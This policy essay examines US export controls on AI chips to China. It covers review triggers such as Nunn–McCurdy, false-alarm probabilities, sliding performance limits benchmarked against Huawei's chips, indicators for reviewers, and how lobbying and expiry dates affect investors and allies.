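A review trigger needs a numerical threshold, someone to measure against it and a required response. The Nunn–McCurdy Act is a well-known example from American defence law. If the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises at least 25 per cent above its current baseline, the programme must end unless the defence secretary certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security. The Sentinel missile passed that threshold in January 2024. By July, its estimated cost had risen by 81 per cent, and the Pentagon certified the programme and continued it. Officials had to explain the overrun and restructure the programme, but the people who decided whether the missile was essential were also the ones who wanted it.

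Export law also has a review trigger for products that foreign suppliers can match. In a 2015 review, which an American trade association had to request, BIS found that a Chinese company could make certain etching machines, which cut patterns into chips, of comparable quality and in sufficient quantity. The United States then dropped its control on those machines, though it has since restricted some more advanced ones. Companies will request a review when a control reduces their sales, but nobody has the same commercial reason to request one that might tighten a control.

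Triggers also give false alarms. If an indicator has a 10 per cent chance each year of crossing its threshold by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

If the law requires two independent indicators to agree, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to 1 per cent and the five-year chance to 5 per cent. But if each indicator detects a real change 80 per cent of the time, both detect it only 64 per cent of the time. A review takes some weeks of staff time, so one indicator should be enough to start it, while an automatic change in the rules should need two.

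### Limits that rise as chips age

Before 2022, American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" in September 2022 and said the United States should instead keep as large a lead as possible. BIS released the first chip rules three weeks later.

Fixed limits go out of date quickly in computing. In the late 1990s the United States restricted exports to China and other countries of computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations a second. A 1997 law made the president wait 180 days after telling Congress before raising the limit. In 1999 Apple began selling a desktop computer that exceeded it, and advertised the machine as a weapon. By 2002 officials had raised the limit to 190,000. The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,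 notes that its extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that officials may update this threshold but have no formula for doing so. Ansari also reports that the compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier is a tenth of the frontier after

6 × log₂ 10 ≈ 20 months.

The Diffusion Rule did contain a self-adjusting limit, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) mentions in its summary. The rule restricted exports of the weights of very large closed models but exempted any model weaker than the best open-weight model, so each better open-weight model raised the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the parts that the November rule removed.

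The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened H200 sales, combines a fixed performance limit with a moving limit on quantity. The quantity limit is a 50 per cent cap, applied to each product separately, that depends on how much of the product American customers buy. This limit works the wrong way as a chip ages. American customers buy fewer H200s as better chips appear, so the allowance stops growing just as the chip becomes less dangerous to sell.

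President Trump's suggestion that Nvidia could sell Blackwells to China in two or three years amounts to a simpler sliding limit. A year earlier, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*, he had said that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips. The two remarks are compatible if Blackwells are no longer among the most advanced chips when they are sold. But The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* quotes him saying, in the same interview as his suggestion, that Blackwells would be obsolete in another year, so officials can't tell how old a chip must be before Nvidia can sell it. His term ends in January 2029, so a three-year wait would leave the decision to his successor.

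An age limit depends on Nvidia's release schedule. If AI speeds up chip design, new generations will arrive sooner and older ones will qualify for sale sooner, even though a takeoff is when the United States would least want to sell them. Nvidia could also make older chips qualify sooner by labeling a modest improvement a new generation.

A formula could instead tie the limit to the best chip China makes. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has a total processing performance of about 8,000, according to the company's published figures. If each of Huawei's next three generations doubles performance on schedule, a limit equal to its best chip would work as follows.

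| Year | Huawei's best chip | H200 (15,800) | Blackwell B200 (about 36,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8,000 | Barred | Barred |
| 2027 | 16,000 | Allowed | Barred |
| 2028 | 32,000 | Allowed | Barred |
| 2029 | 64,000 | Allowed | Allowed |

The formula would make Blackwells available to China in 2029, close to the later of Trump's dates. For now, it is stricter than present policy, because it would have kept H200s out of China in 2026. If Huawei fell two years behind, the Blackwell date would move to 2031 without anyone amending the rule.

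The formula still has weaknesses. The older Ascend 910C, which joins two dies, scores higher than the 950PR by BIS's measure, so the law would have to define what counts as one chip. Huawei could also raise the limit by showing a fast chip that it can make only in small numbers. Requiring a minimum number of sales before a chip counts would partly prevent this. The greatest weakness is that the formula limits the performance of each chip but not the number sold. If Huawei could make only a few hundred thousand of its best chips, selling China a million equally good ones would add a lot of computing power, so the formula also needs a cap on quantity.

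### What to measure

Reviewers would need indicators that bear on the forecast or on the controls' effect.

| Indicator | Who can measure it | Who could distort it | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI-chip output | Epoch AI, chip analysts, intelligence agencies | Huawei, Beijing, Nvidia | Relax limits on chip sales |
| Lag of Chinese models | CAISI, Epoch AI | Chinese developers, officials who choose the tests | Depends on the cause |
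| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | METR, other outside evaluators | AI companies | Tighten controls that work within a year |
| Allied compliance | BIS, host governments, chip-tracking software | Data centres and resellers | Replace some licences with inspections |

Chinese output is the best guide for setting limits on chip sales, for the reason Sullivan and Feldman give in their third world. A review might start when Chinese factories make a quarter as much AI compute as Nvidia sells, which would not require officials to agree on a date for AGI. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Nvidia's total at no more than 4 per cent in 2026. Going from 4 per cent to a quarter would take about two and a half years if the share doubled every year, or four and a half if it grew by half each year. Both Beijing and Nvidia have reasons to exaggerate Huawei's output, so reviewers should not rely on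 announcements.

The lag of Chinese models is harder to use. A shrinking lag could mean that smuggling and rentals are defeating the controls, which would be a reason to enforce them better. It could also mean that better algorithms have made chips less important, which would be a reason to relax the controls. Officials would have to know how much compute went into the Chinese models to tell which. CAISI, the official tester, and BIS, which writes the controls, are both part of the Commerce Department, so the same secretary oversees the controls and the tests used to judge them. A second tester outside the department would help.

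Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is directly relevant to whether timelines are short. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can investigate this, but also that the company decides what they may publish. A company that favours controls could share evidence of a takeoff freely, and one that fears regulation could withhold it. Officials should therefore want similar findings from at least two companies before they turn to measures that work within a year, such as limits on rentals.

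Judging allied compliance depends on records that are only now becoming available. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track chips for government audits. Electricity readings offer a separate check, but Ansari warns that they can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, without further evidence, and that nobody has published an error rate for the method. BIS should require fewer licences for countries that comply well, and could justify stricter requirements for those that don't. If most allies refuse to cooperate, it should also ask whether the control is worth keeping.

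### Waiting, lobbying and unsettled investors

If controls on chip sales had an expiry date, the United States should be glad for China to wait for it. Chinese companies that expect to buy Nvidia's chips in three years have less reason to pay for Huawei's in the meantime, so the controls would do less to speed up Chinese chipmaking. But Beijing might not believe the date, since it turned away most of the H200s it could have had. Some critics would also object that China would know how long it has to hold out. That objection is stronger when Washington wants to lift a control in exchange for a concession, because China won't make a concession to end a control that will soon expire anyway.

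Lobbying is a more serious worry. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Nvidia only had to stop a bill from passing, and it would have the same easy task every few years if a control needed an act of Congress to continue. Letting BIS renew the control after publishing an independent assessment would make it harder for opponents to end it by delay. Permanent rules are also vulnerable to lobbying. The Diffusion Rule had no expiry date for the whole system, yet it did not last until enforcement began.

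Investors and allies dislike frequent changes, but the controls have been unstable since 2022 anyway. Legal 500 notes that the November rule leaves open what happens to a data centre that applies for a licence in time and gets no answer within 90 days. The owner of a data centre could plan around a published formula much more easily, particularly if chips delivered under an old limit stayed legal after the limit changed. Investors would be less comfortable with triggers, because nobody knows when an indicator will cross its threshold, but they could at least follow the same figures as officials.

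An ally might also accept a temporary control more readily than a permanent one. The American satellite rules of 1999 lasted fifteen years with no date by which Congress had to review them. If the United States asked the Dutch government to restrict ASML for five years, with a published review in the fourth, that government could show its parliament an end date and a planned review. It would also know how often American officials have renewed temporary measures, and might reasonably ask for the right to end its own restrictions if the review was never published.
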